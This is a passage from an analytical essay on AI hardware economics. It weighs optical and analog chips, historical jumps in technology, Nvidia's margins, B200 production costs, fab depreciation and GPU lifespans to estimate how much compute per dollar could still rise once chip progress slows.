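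Reports of much larger gains generally leave out parts of the system or describe machines that don't exist yet. BGR's *The Future Of Computer Chips Is Doing More Than Replacing Electricity* repeats claims of a gain of more than 100-fold for the Chinese prototype LightGen and 30 times better energy efficiency for a product from the German company Q.ANT, but doesn't say what the comparisons include. Microsoft's analog optical computer might become 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs, according to IBM's *Computing with light offers two paths forward for AI*, but the hardware tests used at most 4,096 weights.

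Size is probably the most serious obstacle to a low price for optical hardware. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay sceptical of most alternatives to silicon, puts optical components at 10 to 100 times the size of transistors. The essay still describes light as the most promising alternative, because sending many signals through each component could make up for their size.

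### Analog computing inside memory

An analog memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. When the chip applies a voltage to a cell, the current that flows is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. The currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire:

output current = Σ (input voltage × conductance)

The weights stay in the memory, so the chip saves the energy and time of fetching them. Like an optical processor, it has to convert numbers at its input and output. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) notes that converters dominate the power use of many such chips.

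Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues use IBM's Hermes as their example of a fully integrated analog chip. It does 9.8 trillion operations per joule, 12 times as many as Lightmatter's processor but slightly fewer than the B300 does with 4-bit numbers. Its 64 memory grids of 256 × 256 weights hold about 4.2 million weights in total, so a small language model with 8 billion weights would need about 1,900 of these chips. Using fewer chips would mean rewriting the memory cells while the model runs, which would lose much of the benefit.

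Stacking transistors and memory in layers could fit more of them on a chip. *200 mm Wafer-Scale Monolithic 3D Integration of Atomic Layer-Deposited Oxide Semiconductors* (2026) describes devices built this way on a 200-millimetre wafer, and a design for a four-layer analog chip to run language models. The devices worked, but the gains for language models are estimates from a model of the system, and according to the paper, larger demonstrations must confirm them.

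Temperature, interference and small differences between components can also cause errors in analog circuits. According to the sceptical essay, most analog computing companies have failed or switched to digital logic. Taalas's hard-wired chip also keeps its weights in place, but it is digital, so it largely avoids these errors.

### From a 100-fold saving to a 4 per cent gain

Suppose a digital system uses 100 joules for some task, and a new analog or optical chip does the arithmetic with a hundredth of the energy. Suppose also that cooling and power supply add a quarter to the energy the rest of the system uses. These numbers are invented.

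| Use of energy | Digital system (joules) | New system (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40 | 0.4 |
| Memory and moving data | 40 | 40 |
| Converting signals | 0 | 9.6 |
| Cooling and power supply | 20 | 12.5 |
| Total | 100 | 62.5 |

The 100-fold saving makes the whole system 1.6 times as energy-efficient. Lightmatter uses the same reasoning against carbon nanotube computers, arguing that better transistors can at most double efficiency because wires use about half of a processor's energy.

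The effect on performance per dollar is smaller still. The sceptical essay estimates that energy makes up 5 to 10 per cent of a data centre's costs. At 10 per cent, the new system lowers total cost from $100 to $96.25, so a dollar buys 4 per cent more computing. Free energy would raise that to only 11 per cent. These figures assume that the new hardware costs the same as existing hardware of the same speed, which none of these prototypes has shown.

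Energy efficiency is worth more where power is scarce. A data centre with a fixed power supply could do 1.6 times as much work using the new chips, but its owner would still have to buy them.

### Superconducting and reversible circuits

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. Superconducting circuits use this to send tiny pulses of current with almost no loss, and their switches can be very fast. They could eliminate most of the energy used in switching and wiring. But they usually have to stay at about 4 kelvin, and even a perfect refrigerator releasing heat at room temperature would use 74 joules to remove one joule from the chip. A thousandfold energy saving on the chip would shrink to about 13-fold, and real refrigerators are several times less efficient. Superconducting switches are also much larger than modern transistors, which makes it expensive to put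 enough memory and logic on a chip.

Reversible circuits try to recover the energy that ordinary circuits throw away. An ordinary circuit charges a wire and later drains the charge, turning the stored energy into heat. A reversible circuit moves the charge slowly back into the power supply. If the wire has resistance R and capacitance C, the circuit works at voltage V, and each change takes a time t much longer than R × C, then:

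energy lost per change ≈ C × V² × (R × C ÷ t)

If the circuit takes twice as long, it loses half as much energy. To get below Landauer's bound, it must also store intermediate results instead of erasing them, and later undo the steps that produced them. This takes extra operations and memory, as a commenter on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* points out.

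The slower speed would be very costly at today's prices. If a reversible chip cost $30,000, as an H100 did in 2023, and used a tenth of the energy per operation but ran at a tenth of the speed, a buyer would need ten of them to match one H100. The buyer would spend an extra $270,000 on hardware to save $2,700 of the H100's $3,000 five-year electricity bill. Reversible chips would need to be far cheaper than today's accelerators, or electricity far more expensive, for the energy savings to cover the extra hardware cost.

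Neither technology seems to have a recent result comparable to Lightmatter's complete processor, which runs standard AI models. The sceptical essay dismisses superconducting computers but says reversible ones might be useful in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to remove.

### Has a new technology always arrived in time?

Computing has changed technology before, which is one argument for expecting a successor to silicon. Another commenter on the *Super-Exponential* post adds that successors often look impractical until new materials or an urgent need make people reconsider them. The approximate dates of the past changes are below.

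| Change | Years when new computers used both | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Relays to vacuum tubes | Mid-1940s to early 1950s | Jumped |
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | Mid-1950s to early 1960s | Kept growing, with no comparable jump |
| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | Mid-1960s to early 1970s | Kept growing, then slowed in the 1970s |

The first electronic computers brought a jump in performance per dollar. The Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical machine from 1944, did about three additions a second. ENIAC, finished in late 1945 with some 18,000 vacuum tubes, did about 5,000. Both cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so additions per dollar rose at least several hundredfold. The gain in useful work was smaller, because ENIAC's operators could need days to rewire it for a new problem. The jump fits the break that Nordhaus found around 1944.

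The later changes were more gradual. In 1959 IBM delivered the 7090, a transistor version of its vacuum-tube 709 that was about six times as fast. That was a large improvement for one generation of computers, but less than tenfold, and it came 12 years after the invention of the transistor.

Most of the gain from integrated circuits came from manufacturers steadily improving them after the switch, not from a large initial drop in price. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, puts the price of a single transistor at $1 in 1960 and that of a modern chip with a billion transistors at under $3. At those prices, the cost per transistor halved about 28 times in roughly six decades.

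It is harder to judge from three cases whether successors arrive in time. Vacuum tubes were common in radios before engineers used them in computers, and transistors were in hearing aids before they replaced tubes. By this standard, stacked memory and optical links look like the best candidates today, since both already sell for other uses. Superconducting and reversible logic have no comparable market to pay for their development.

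When Dennard scaling failed, no new kind of switch was ready to replace the silicon transistor. The GPUs that took over much of the work from CPUs used the same transistors in a different design. Kressel expects innovation to keep moving to new sources, such as packaging and faster connections between chips. This is a good argument that progress will continue somewhere, but not that a new device will arrive when one is needed.

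The sceptical essay argues that an easy successor to silicon would probably exist by now, because many people have looked for one and the reward would be enormous. A reader objected that this reasoning would rule out breakthroughs in general. The objection is fair, because the same argument would have counted against the transistor in 1946. Still, decades of failed attempts are some evidence against a successor in the next few years. If the prototypes of 2025 took as long as the transistor did to reach a major commercial computer, they would get there in the late 2030s.

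### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived:

size of jump = years the old trend would have needed − years it took

In this study, a jump is large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly departs from the earlier trend. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 32 per cent of the trends had at least one. On average, each trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump per year, and these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress.

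These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12. Its rough guess is that about a third of those, or four of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

Neither rate gives the chance of a tenfold gain in computing, which was not among the trends AI Impacts studied. AI Impacts measures a gain by how many years ahead of the trend it arrives, so a very large gain can look unremarkable in a fast-growing field. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.2 years, a tenfold gain that takes two years is only 5.3 years early, which is too small for AI Impacts to count. At that rate, a 100-year jump would require an improvement of about 50 trillion times. If the trend had already slowed to a doubling every five years,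 the same tenfold gain would be about 15 years early, which counts as moderate.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) finds that trends in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, including less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The first nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive energy. The first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a short message from more than a week to a few hours, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

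Energy per multiplication is a single feature in this sense, while performance per dollar also depends on memory, manufacturing, cooling and price. The prototypes fit the pattern, since their gains are largest on the narrowest measures. New hardware therefore looks unlikely to bring a tenfold jump in performance per dollar within the next few years.

Grace also finds that jumps often come with a change in the growth rate. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 kelvin a year until a new family of materials produced a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. If a new kind of hardware did overtake silicon, it might likewise restart exponential growth instead of bringing only a one-time gain.

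## Lower prices for the same chips

Sellers can raise performance per dollar without new hardware by charging less for the chips they already make. Nvidia has room to do this, since its B200 sells for about five times what it costs to make. Most of the difference is profit, which the end of progress would reduce only if it brought more competition or weaker demand. Some people expect large price cuts once chips stop improving, because buyers would no longer have to pay for research, new fabs or patents, but those savings alone would leave the profit in place.

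### The argument from research, fabs and patents

A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave four reasons why computing would become cheaper if Moore's law stopped completely. Research, which makes up most of a processor's price, would end. Nobody would need to build new chip factories, which account for most of the manufacturing cost. Owners could spread the price of a computer over 20 years instead of three. Patents would also expire, so other companies could make the same chips. The commenter's example was Intel's 8080 processor, which cost about $350 when it was new in the 1970s and $3.50 by the end of the decade.

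González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, made a similar argument about manufacturing. Chip makers could replace their equipment less often and drastically cut their investment in new processes, making transistors much cheaper. Designers could then afford to put many more specialised circuits on a chip. *Slowing Moore’s Law* is less optimistic, arguing that if all research ended, manufacturers could still get some extra efficiency out of their existing lines, but prices would soon level off.

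The 8080 is a poor example, because its price fell a hundredfold while processors were improving very quickly. By the end of the decade buyers could get better processors for little money, and manufacturers were still learning to make chips more cheaply. The 8080 therefore shows how rapid progress lowers the price of an old chip, which is nearly the opposite of what the commenter wanted to show.

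Another commenter doubted that research would end. Companies might respond to diminishing returns by spending more on research to stay competitive, which could raise prices, as it has for medicines. The first commenter replied that they did not expect research to end either, and were only working out what would follow if it did.

So far the industry has behaved more like the drug companies. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* cites an estimate that research effort on chips grew about eightfold from 1995 to 2015, and by the end of that period progress was slowing. Equipping a large fab for N2 costs nearly twice as much as for N5, according to Bajarin's figures. The savings González expected depend on progress stopping, because research and fabs can take up more of each dollar while it is only slowing.

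### Why nobody sells ten-year-old chips

One reply to the four reasons was that, if they were right, old chips would already be the cheapest way to compute, but new chips offer far more computing per dollar. A company making old chips could copy a ten-year-old design without doing any research and use an old fab, and the patents would have expired.

The absence of cheap chips with ten-year-old designs is evidence that savings on research, fabs and patents could not lower prices more than about 23-fold, but it is little evidence against a fivefold or tenfold reduction. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.2 years, a new chip offers 23 times as much performance per dollar as a ten-year-old design at its original price. Suppose a company saved so much on research, fabs and patents that it could sell the old chip for a tenth of that price. The new chip would still offer 2.3 times as much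 performance per dollar, even before counting the old chip's higher electricity use.

A five-year-old design would be a better test, because it is only about five times behind. But rivals can't freely copy a chip that recent, because patents generally last 20 years. Most of the patents on a ten-year-old chip are still in force too. By the time they expire, the chip is about 500 times behind, which is more than any plausible saving could make up for.

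### Past costs and future competitors

Another reply was that development costs don't set prices. By the time a company sells a chip, it has already spent the money on developing it, whatever price it charges. The price depends on what buyers will pay and what competitors charge. High development costs can keep prices up by keeping competitors out, but those are the costs of developing the chips on sale now, not future ones. On this view, the end of progress might even raise prices, because buyers will pay more for a computer they expect to stay useful for longer.

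This is right about any single sale. But over several generations, a company has to expect to recover its development costs, or it will stop developing chips. The end of progress would also make it easier to compete. Today, with a doubling time of 2.2 years, a company that needs three years to match the leading chip is behind by a factor of 2.6 when it releases its product. If the leading chip stopped improving, the company's product would match it after those three years.

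So the commenter's conclusion may be partly right, but for a different reason. Prices would fall because buyers had more choice, rather than because a cost had disappeared from the accounts. That would take several years, and the new competitors would also need good software, memory and fab capacity.

### How much of the price pays for research

A commenter on the *Super-Exponential* post looked up how chip companies spend their revenue and compared them with the tyre maker Goodyear, as an example of a company whose product changes little from year to year. The figures are in billions of dollars.

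| Company | Revenue | Cost of products sold | Research | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, year to January 2024 | 61 | 17 | 9 | 33 |
| AMD, 2023 | 23 | 12 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Goodyear, latest year at the time | 20 | 17 | None listed | Not given |

Nvidia spent about 15 per cent of its revenue on research, and AMD spent 26 per cent. If both companies stopped research and passed the whole saving on to customers, performance per dollar would rise about 1.2-fold for Nvidia's chips and 1.35-fold for AMD's. Cotra's list includes a factor of two for spreading research costs over longer product cycles, which looks too high for Nvidia's and AMD's own research. Chip prices also cover some of their suppliers' research, as part of the cost of products sold, but that entire cost was only 28 per cent of Nvidia's revenue.

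In the year in the table, 54 per cent of Nvidia's revenue was operating profit. A year earlier, the figure was 15 per cent (about $4 billion on revenue of $27 billion). With the same costs and a 15 per cent profit, Nvidia's prices would have been 46 per cent lower, and a dollar would have bought 1.85 times as much computing.

### What a B200 costs to make

The B200 costs Nvidia about $6,400, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

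| Part | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, 192 gigabytes | $2,900 |
| Packaging, which joins the processor and memory | $1,100 |
| Processors and memory lost when packaging fails | $1,000 |
| Two processor dies | $900 |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | About $500 |
| Total | $6,400 |

The least certain cost is the loss from failed packages. If a finished package fails its test, Nvidia can't recover the processor dies or the memory inside it. Epoch AI assumes 65 to 95 per cent of packages work, which puts the loss at $420 to $1,700 per good chip. The memory estimate is more certain, at $14 to $17 per gigabyte.

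The B200 reportedly sells for $30,000 to $40,000. If Nvidia sold it at its production cost of $6,400, buyers would get 4.7 to 6.3 times as much performance per dollar. Nvidia couldn't stay in business at that price, because it wouldn't cover research, software or any other expense. Nvidia also sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, probably at lower margins. Its gross margin across all products has been about 73 per cent, and at that margin, selling everything at cost would raise performance per dollar 3.7-fold.

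A tenfold price cut would need Nvidia's suppliers to charge less as well. A $32,000 chip would have to sell for $3,200, half of what Nvidia now pays for its parts and assembly. Those payments could fall, because they include the suppliers' profits. The memory maker SK hynix had an operating margin of 76 per cent, according to Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), an article from a venture capital firm. If the B200's memory earned the same margin and were instead sold without profit, the chip's production cost would fall to about $4,200. Nvidia's price could then fall seven- to ninefold, but only if neither Nvidia nor the memory maker made any profit on the chip.

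Memory is also a growing part of the cost. In Epoch AI's estimates for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory's share of component spending rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025, while processor dies stayed at 13 to 14 per cent. Total spending on components went from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for two-thirds of the increase. The exact shares are uncertain, and memory's in late 2025 could have been as low as 54 per cent or as high as 73 per cent if every component's cost was at an extreme of its estimated range.

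At those shares, halving the price of processor dies would lower the total component cost by only 6 or 7 per cent, while halving the price of memory would lower it by almost a third. Arguments about the cost of leading-edge logic fabs therefore apply to only a small part of an AI chip's component cost.

The spending figures also support the view that margins are high. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, more than the total cost of components for the whole year.

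### From the chip to the data centre

In the discussion under *Slowdown After 2028*, Dean expected a fall in Nvidia's margin to bring a fourfold gain in performance per dollar. That is close to the 3.7-fold gain from selling everything at cost. It would leave Nvidia almost no margin unless its suppliers also cut their prices.

A reply objected that Nvidia's margin is only about 25 per cent of the cost of a data centre. If so, removing it completely would increase performance per dollar by a factor of 1.33 (1 ÷ 0.75). The reply quoted SemiAnalysis figures for a one-gigawatt data centre: $22 billion for Nvidia's products, $34 billion for all computing equipment, and about $50 billion including buildings and other infrastructure.

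These figures give a somewhat larger share than the reply's 25 per cent. Nvidia's products make up $22 billion of the $50 billion total, or 44 per cent. At a gross margin of 73 per cent, $16 billion of that is gross profit, which is 32 per cent of the total. Removing all of it would raise performance per dollar 1.47-fold. The reply's figure would be about right if Nvidia kept a gross margin of 37 per cent, and the reply did say that the margin would not fall to zero.

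A partial fall in the margin works out as:

gain = (1 − new margin) ÷ (1 − old margin)

The table starts from a margin of 73 per cent and leaves the other $28 billion of the data centre's cost unchanged.

| Nvidia's new gross margin | Gain on Nvidia's products | Gain on the whole data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9× | 1.25× |
| 30% | 2.6× | 1.4× |
| 15% | 3.1× | 1.4× |
| 0% | 3.7× | 1.5× |

AMD's gross margin in 2023 was 48 per cent, and Goodyear's was 15. A chip maker that still has to maintain complicated software and faces only a few competitors will probably keep a margin closer to AMD's. For Nvidia in a mature market, 30 to 50 per cent seems a reasonable guess. That would make its products about two to two and a half times cheaper and the whole data centre 1.25 to 1.4 times cheaper.

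The second column depends heavily on a data centre's other costs. Nesov separately estimated the costs per chip for a site with 100,000 H100s at $33,800 for servers, about $10,000 for networking, and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. If 90 per cent of the server price were margin, which is an extreme assumption, removing it would save 62 per cent of the total and bring a 2.6-fold gain. With a 73 per cent margin, the gain would be twofold. In Nesov's estimate, other costs come to 45 cents for each dollar spent on servers, compared with $1.27 for each dollar spent on Nvidia's products in the reply. The figures differ partly because servers also contain other companies' parts.

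Even the 2.6-fold gain would equal less than three years of progress at the 1.4-fold yearly growth that Nesov assumed. According to the reply, the cost of data centre buildings, cooling and networking might also keep falling after chips stopped improving.

A fall in Nvidia's margin would change little for Google, which already avoids paying most of that margin by designing its own chips. A lower margin would help buyers that depend on Nvidia, whose chips still account for most of the spending.

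### Fabs after the equipment is paid for

A fab's owner buys the equipment before selling any wafers, then spreads the cost over several years in its accounts. This charge is called depreciation:

depreciation per wafer = cost of equipment ÷ (wafers per year × years)

Bajarin estimates that equipment to make 50,000 N2 wafers a month costs $28 to $30 billion. Over five years, a common depreciation period for chip-making equipment, the fab makes three million wafers, so depreciation is about $9,700 per wafer, or a third of the $30,000 price of an N2 wafer. N5 equipment cost about $16 billion for the same capacity, or $5,300 per wafer. Epoch AI assumes a wafer price of $17,000 for the B200's process, which is in the N5 family, so depreciation is again about a third of the price. Both figures assume that the fab runs at full capacity.

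After five years the charge ends, although most of the equipment still works. If the owner passed on the whole saving, the wafer would be about 1.5 times cheaper. This would be a one-time gain, but a chip's price would stay far above the small marginal cost the commenter predicted, because the owner would still have to pay for electricity, materials, staff, repairs and replacements for worn-out machines.

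Owners don't have to pass the saving on, either. When demand is strong, a fab that has paid for its equipment earns more profit from the same wafers. TSMC began making N5 wafers in volume in 2020, so its first N5 equipment has reached the end of a five-year depreciation schedule, yet the company plans to raise prices for old processes as well as new ones from 2027. The planned increase fits the point about past costs, although TSMC is still depreciating the N5 equipment it added in later years.

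Buyers of AI chips would save little in any case. Saving a third of the $900 cost of the B200's processor dies would take off about $300, which is less than 5 per cent of the production cost and at most 1 per cent of the price. If depreciation made up a similar share of the memory's price, removing it would save roughly another $1,000. Together, these savings and the lower loss from failed packages would cut the chip's production cost by about a quarter.

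The idea that nobody would build new fabs also assumes that demand stops growing. If chips stopped improving while AI companies still wanted more computing power, they could get it only by buying more chips, and manufacturers would need more fabs. But the new fabs could be copies of existing ones, so they should be cheaper to build and reach full output sooner than fabs for a new process.

### Chip markets where progress slowed

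When Intel's desktop processors began improving more slowly in an earlier period, the prices of existing chips also fell more slowly. Flamm's matched-model index, which tracks those price cuts, slowed much like the index that corrects for quality. If slower progress made existing chips cheaper, the matched-model index should have fallen faster.

The likely reason is that better chips force sellers to cut the price of older ones. When a new processor does twice as much for the same money, few buyers will pay the old price for last year's model. With no better processor on the way, the seller can keep the price the same. Intel also had only one serious competitor in desktop processors, which was weak for much of that period.

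The case is an imperfect test because Intel kept spending heavily on research and new fabs, so the savings the LessWrong commenter described never became available. A complete stop might have let competitors catch up and brought prices down later.

Memory should be a fairer test of competition, because different makers' chips are nearly interchangeable. In an earlier version of the price study, Flamm found that memory prices had also been falling more slowly. Few companies make memory now, and its price depends heavily on supply and demand. Makers can earn margins like the one Wing reports for SK hynix when memory is scarce, and some have sold at a loss when there was too much of it. Prices at either extreme are therefore a poor measure of how fast memory technology is improving.

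In both markets, prices fell more slowly when technical progress slowed, and Flamm's data show no compensating drop. This is decent evidence that slower progress doesn't automatically bring a price cut, but weaker evidence about what would happen many years after progress had stopped.

### Few sellers and scarce supply

In 2024 the investor David Cahn predicted that the price of renting GPUs would fall towards the cost of running them, because new companies kept entering the business and they all offered much the same service. Prices usually fall this way in industries with high fixed costs and many sellers, such as airlines. But GPU rents rose in 2026, even though there were many sellers. Competition pushes prices down to running costs only when sellers have spare capacity, and in 2026 they had little.

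When capacity is short, the price depends on what computing is worth to the buyer who wants it most. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month to rent 110,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, about twice the going short-term rate, according to *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*. That is about $8,200 per GPU each month, more than a B200 costs to make, although the rent also covers servers, power and a building.

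The essay argues that rents could go much higher. If a program running on one H100 could do the work of a software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year at current salaries, 15 times the short-term price. The essay acknowledges that millions of extra engineers would make each one less valuable, but it is right that better AI models can raise the price of unchanged chips. Algorithms could keep improving after hardware stopped, so prices might be higher for years afterward.

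High prices also encourage manufacturers to expand, which should eventually bring prices down. This happens slowly with chips because a new fab takes years to build and few companies can afford one. Single machines cost almost $100 million, according to Soft Machines. The few remaining chipmakers may expand cautiously, since a fab built for a boom can lose a lot of money if demand falls. Nvidia expects over $1 trillion in orders for its current and next generations of chips, according to Wing. That equals about four years of total spending on AI chips at the late-2025 rate, although the orders include whole servers.

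A fall in demand could lower prices much sooner. If AI companies cut their spending, Nvidia and the memory makers would have factories and supply contracts sized for a much larger market, and would have to compete for the remaining orders. Nvidia's operating profit rose from 15 to 54 per cent of revenue within a year when demand took off, and that share could presumably fall as quickly. This could be the fastest of the one-time gains, because nobody would have to design a chip or build a fab first. It would also be the easiest to lose, because prices could rise again as soon as demand recovered.

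## Longer use of each chip

Much of the cost of owning an AI chip is the value it loses as better chips come out. If better chips stopped coming, the chip would keep that value, so it would cost less to own even if its price didn't change.

### The user cost of a chip

Economists call the cost of owning a machine for a year its user cost. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson published the standard formula in 1967, and JHU Econ's *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* derives it by comparing two investments. An investor can leave money in the bank and earn interest, or buy a machine, rent it out for a year and then sell it. The two pay equally well only if the rent covers the lost interest, the wear on the machine and any fall in the price of such machines. For chips:

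yearly cost = price × (interest + wear + yearly fall in value caused by better chips)

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, interest and wear are 10 per cent each, and the performance per dollar of new chips rises 37 per cent a year, doubling every 2.2 years. After a year, $1 buys 1.37 times as much computing, so computing that used to cost $1 costs 73 cents. A buyer would then pay at most 73 per cent of the original price for the old chip, so better chips have cut its value by 27 per cent.

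| | Chips improve by 37% a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Wear | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Fall in value caused by better chips | $8,100 | $0 |
| Yearly cost | $14,100 | $6,000 |
| Share of the price | 47% | 20% |

The yearly cost falls about 2.2-fold, slightly more than Cotra's factor of two for longer use. Adding the percentages gives about 2.4-fold, which is a little too high because a chip that has already lost 27 per cent of its value has less left to lose through wear.

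Cotra's method was to spread the purchase price over more years. Because of interest, doubling the period doesn't halve the yearly cost. At 10 per cent interest, paying off a $30,000 chip costs about $12,100 a year over three years and $6,900 a year over six, a 1.75-fold reduction.

The result also depends on the assumed rates. *Deficits, Interest Rates, and the User Cost of Capital* (Gale and Orszag, 2005) uses 15 per cent a year for wear on business equipment in general, which would lower the saving to 2.1-fold. Its formula also includes corporate tax, but the tax multiplies the whole cost, so it cancels out of the comparison if the tax rules stay the same. If chips had been improving by 49 per cent a year, Epoch AI's recent figure, the saving would be 2.6-fold. If progress slowed from a doubling every 2.2 years to one every five, rather than stopping, the saving would be 1.4-fold.

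An owner could benefit from this saving in the first year, without waiting six, because a chip that holds its value costs less to own from the start. But it would hold its value only if buyers believed that nothing better was coming. Anyone who believed that after the flat stretch in Epoch AI's data from 2023 to mid-2024 would soon have been wrong.

### Electricity and buildings

The end of progress would not make electricity or buildings cheaper. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the full price of an H100 bought in 2023 at $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage. Running it costs about $0.40 an hour, mostly for space in a data centre. At 70 per cent use, that comes to about $2,500 a year.

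| | Chips improve by 37% a year | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| User cost of the hardware | $18,800 | $8,000 |
| Electricity and space | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Total per year | $21,300 | $10,500 |

The saving is now almost exactly twofold. A different calculation gives a similar result. According to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, land, power, cooling and similar items make up 30 to 50 per cent of data-centre spending. If these items lose 3 per cent of their value a year, the rate Gale and Orszag use for structures, the saving on the whole data centre is 1.8- to 2.1-fold before counting electricity.

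If the hardware's price had already halved for other reasons, Zeoli's running costs would make up a larger share of the total cost, and the saving would be 1.8-fold.

Like Cotra's factor for longer use, this saving raises operations per dollar over a chip's life but not FLOP/s per dollar of hardware. A developer who needs a cluster for a four-month training run would still benefit, because the run's cost includes only four months of ownership, and those months would cost about half as much.

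### How often chips fail

The 10 per cent allowance for wear looks high compared with the failure rates of AI chips so far. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. The annual replacement rates were therefore 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, although with so few failures the true rates could be several times higher. The chips were also busy only about half the time.

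Much higher figures are common. In *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), the data scientist David Bader estimates that 9 per cent of GPUs fail each year. Zeoli traces this widely quoted figure to Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs and memory stopped the run 220 times in 54 days, a rate of about nine stoppages a year per 100 chips. Most memory errors need only a restart, so this rate is not the share of chips that fail permanently.

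Failure rates in larger clusters can cause the same confusion. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is 17.5 failures a year per 100 GPUs, almost exactly Meta's rate in the Llama 3 run if all 419 unplanned stoppages are counted. Such failures are expensive because the GPUs in a training run work in step and one fault can halt them all, but one can infer little from them about how long a chip lasts.

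The best long record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran 18,688 GPUs for nearly seven years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* found that reliability depended on how well the machine carried heat away. The operators had to rework the GPU assemblies or circuit boards three times. Goedecke reads the survival curves as showing that more than 95 per cent of GPUs in the best-cooled part of the machine still worked after three years. After six years, the share still working ranged from over 90 per cent in the coolest positions to just over 60 per cent in the warmest. The six-year figures imply losses of roughly 2 to 8 per cent a year.

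If wear were 2 per cent instead of 10, the end of progress would bring a 2.5-fold saving after accounting for electricity and space. I would not rely on that, because owners would then want to keep chips for 15 or 20 years, and nobody has run AI accelerators that long. Newer chips may also age differently. Per chip, Delta's H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as its A100s. Both have the same number of spare memory rows to replace faulty ones, although the H100s have 2.4 times as much memory.

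### Old chips still at work

Some writers estimate that AI chips last only one to three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* says technical analyses have converged on that range and cites an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the architect's remark to an anonymous investor's 2024 post, which apparently quoted a paid interview. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the claim, but also reports a statement by Amin Vahdat, Google's head of AI infrastructure, that the company still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity.

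Other evidence also points to longer lives. Google's cloud business shut down its last P100s in September 2026 after nine years, and Zeoli notes that they still worked. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has never retired a working A100 server before the end of its life, its chief executive said in Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer*. ServerNews' *AWS* cautions that executives have a reason to reassure investors about how long chips last, but customers are signing contracts for old chips. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has one for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's release.

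These chips stay in use partly because computing is scarce. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* explains another reason, which is that owners of older data halls can't simply replace their A100s with better chips. An older hall can supply about 20 kilowatts to a rack of servers, while a rack of Nvidia's newest chips needs 120 to 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling.

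Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a working chip becomes worthless when its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns. In 2020, AWS charged $4.10 an hour for an A100, which cost about $0.40 an hour to run. If rents fell by 27 per cent a year, the chip would still cover its running costs for more than seven years. By Zeoli's figures, A100 rents have fallen by 18 per cent a year, and at that rate the chip would cover its running costs for almost 12 years.

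So owners already have good reason to use chips for longer than the three years in a simple version of Cotra's argument. Most of the saving would come from old chips earning as much as new ones, and much less from extra years of use. If chips lose 18 per cent of their value a year, the saving after the costs of electricity and space is only 1.7-fold. The 18 per cent could be too high or too low, because the 2020 rent was a list price and scarcity has pushed up recent rents.

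Chips stop being useful for the largest training runs long before they wear out. For the V100 and newer designs, Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and its last use in training one of the ten largest models of the time. Without better chips, old ones could keep doing this work until they wore out.

### The dispute over depreciation

The big cloud companies have mostly lengthened the period over which they depreciate their servers, according to an Economist article quoted in DSHR's Blog (2025). TheCUBE Research's *Resetting GPU Depreciation* covers Amazon's first change.

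| Company | Change in the assumed life of servers |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Three to four years in 2020, five to six in 2024, back to five for some servers in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Four to six years in 2022 |
| Alphabet | Four to six years in 2023 |
| Oracle | Five to six years in 2024 |
| Meta | Five to five and a half years in 2025 |

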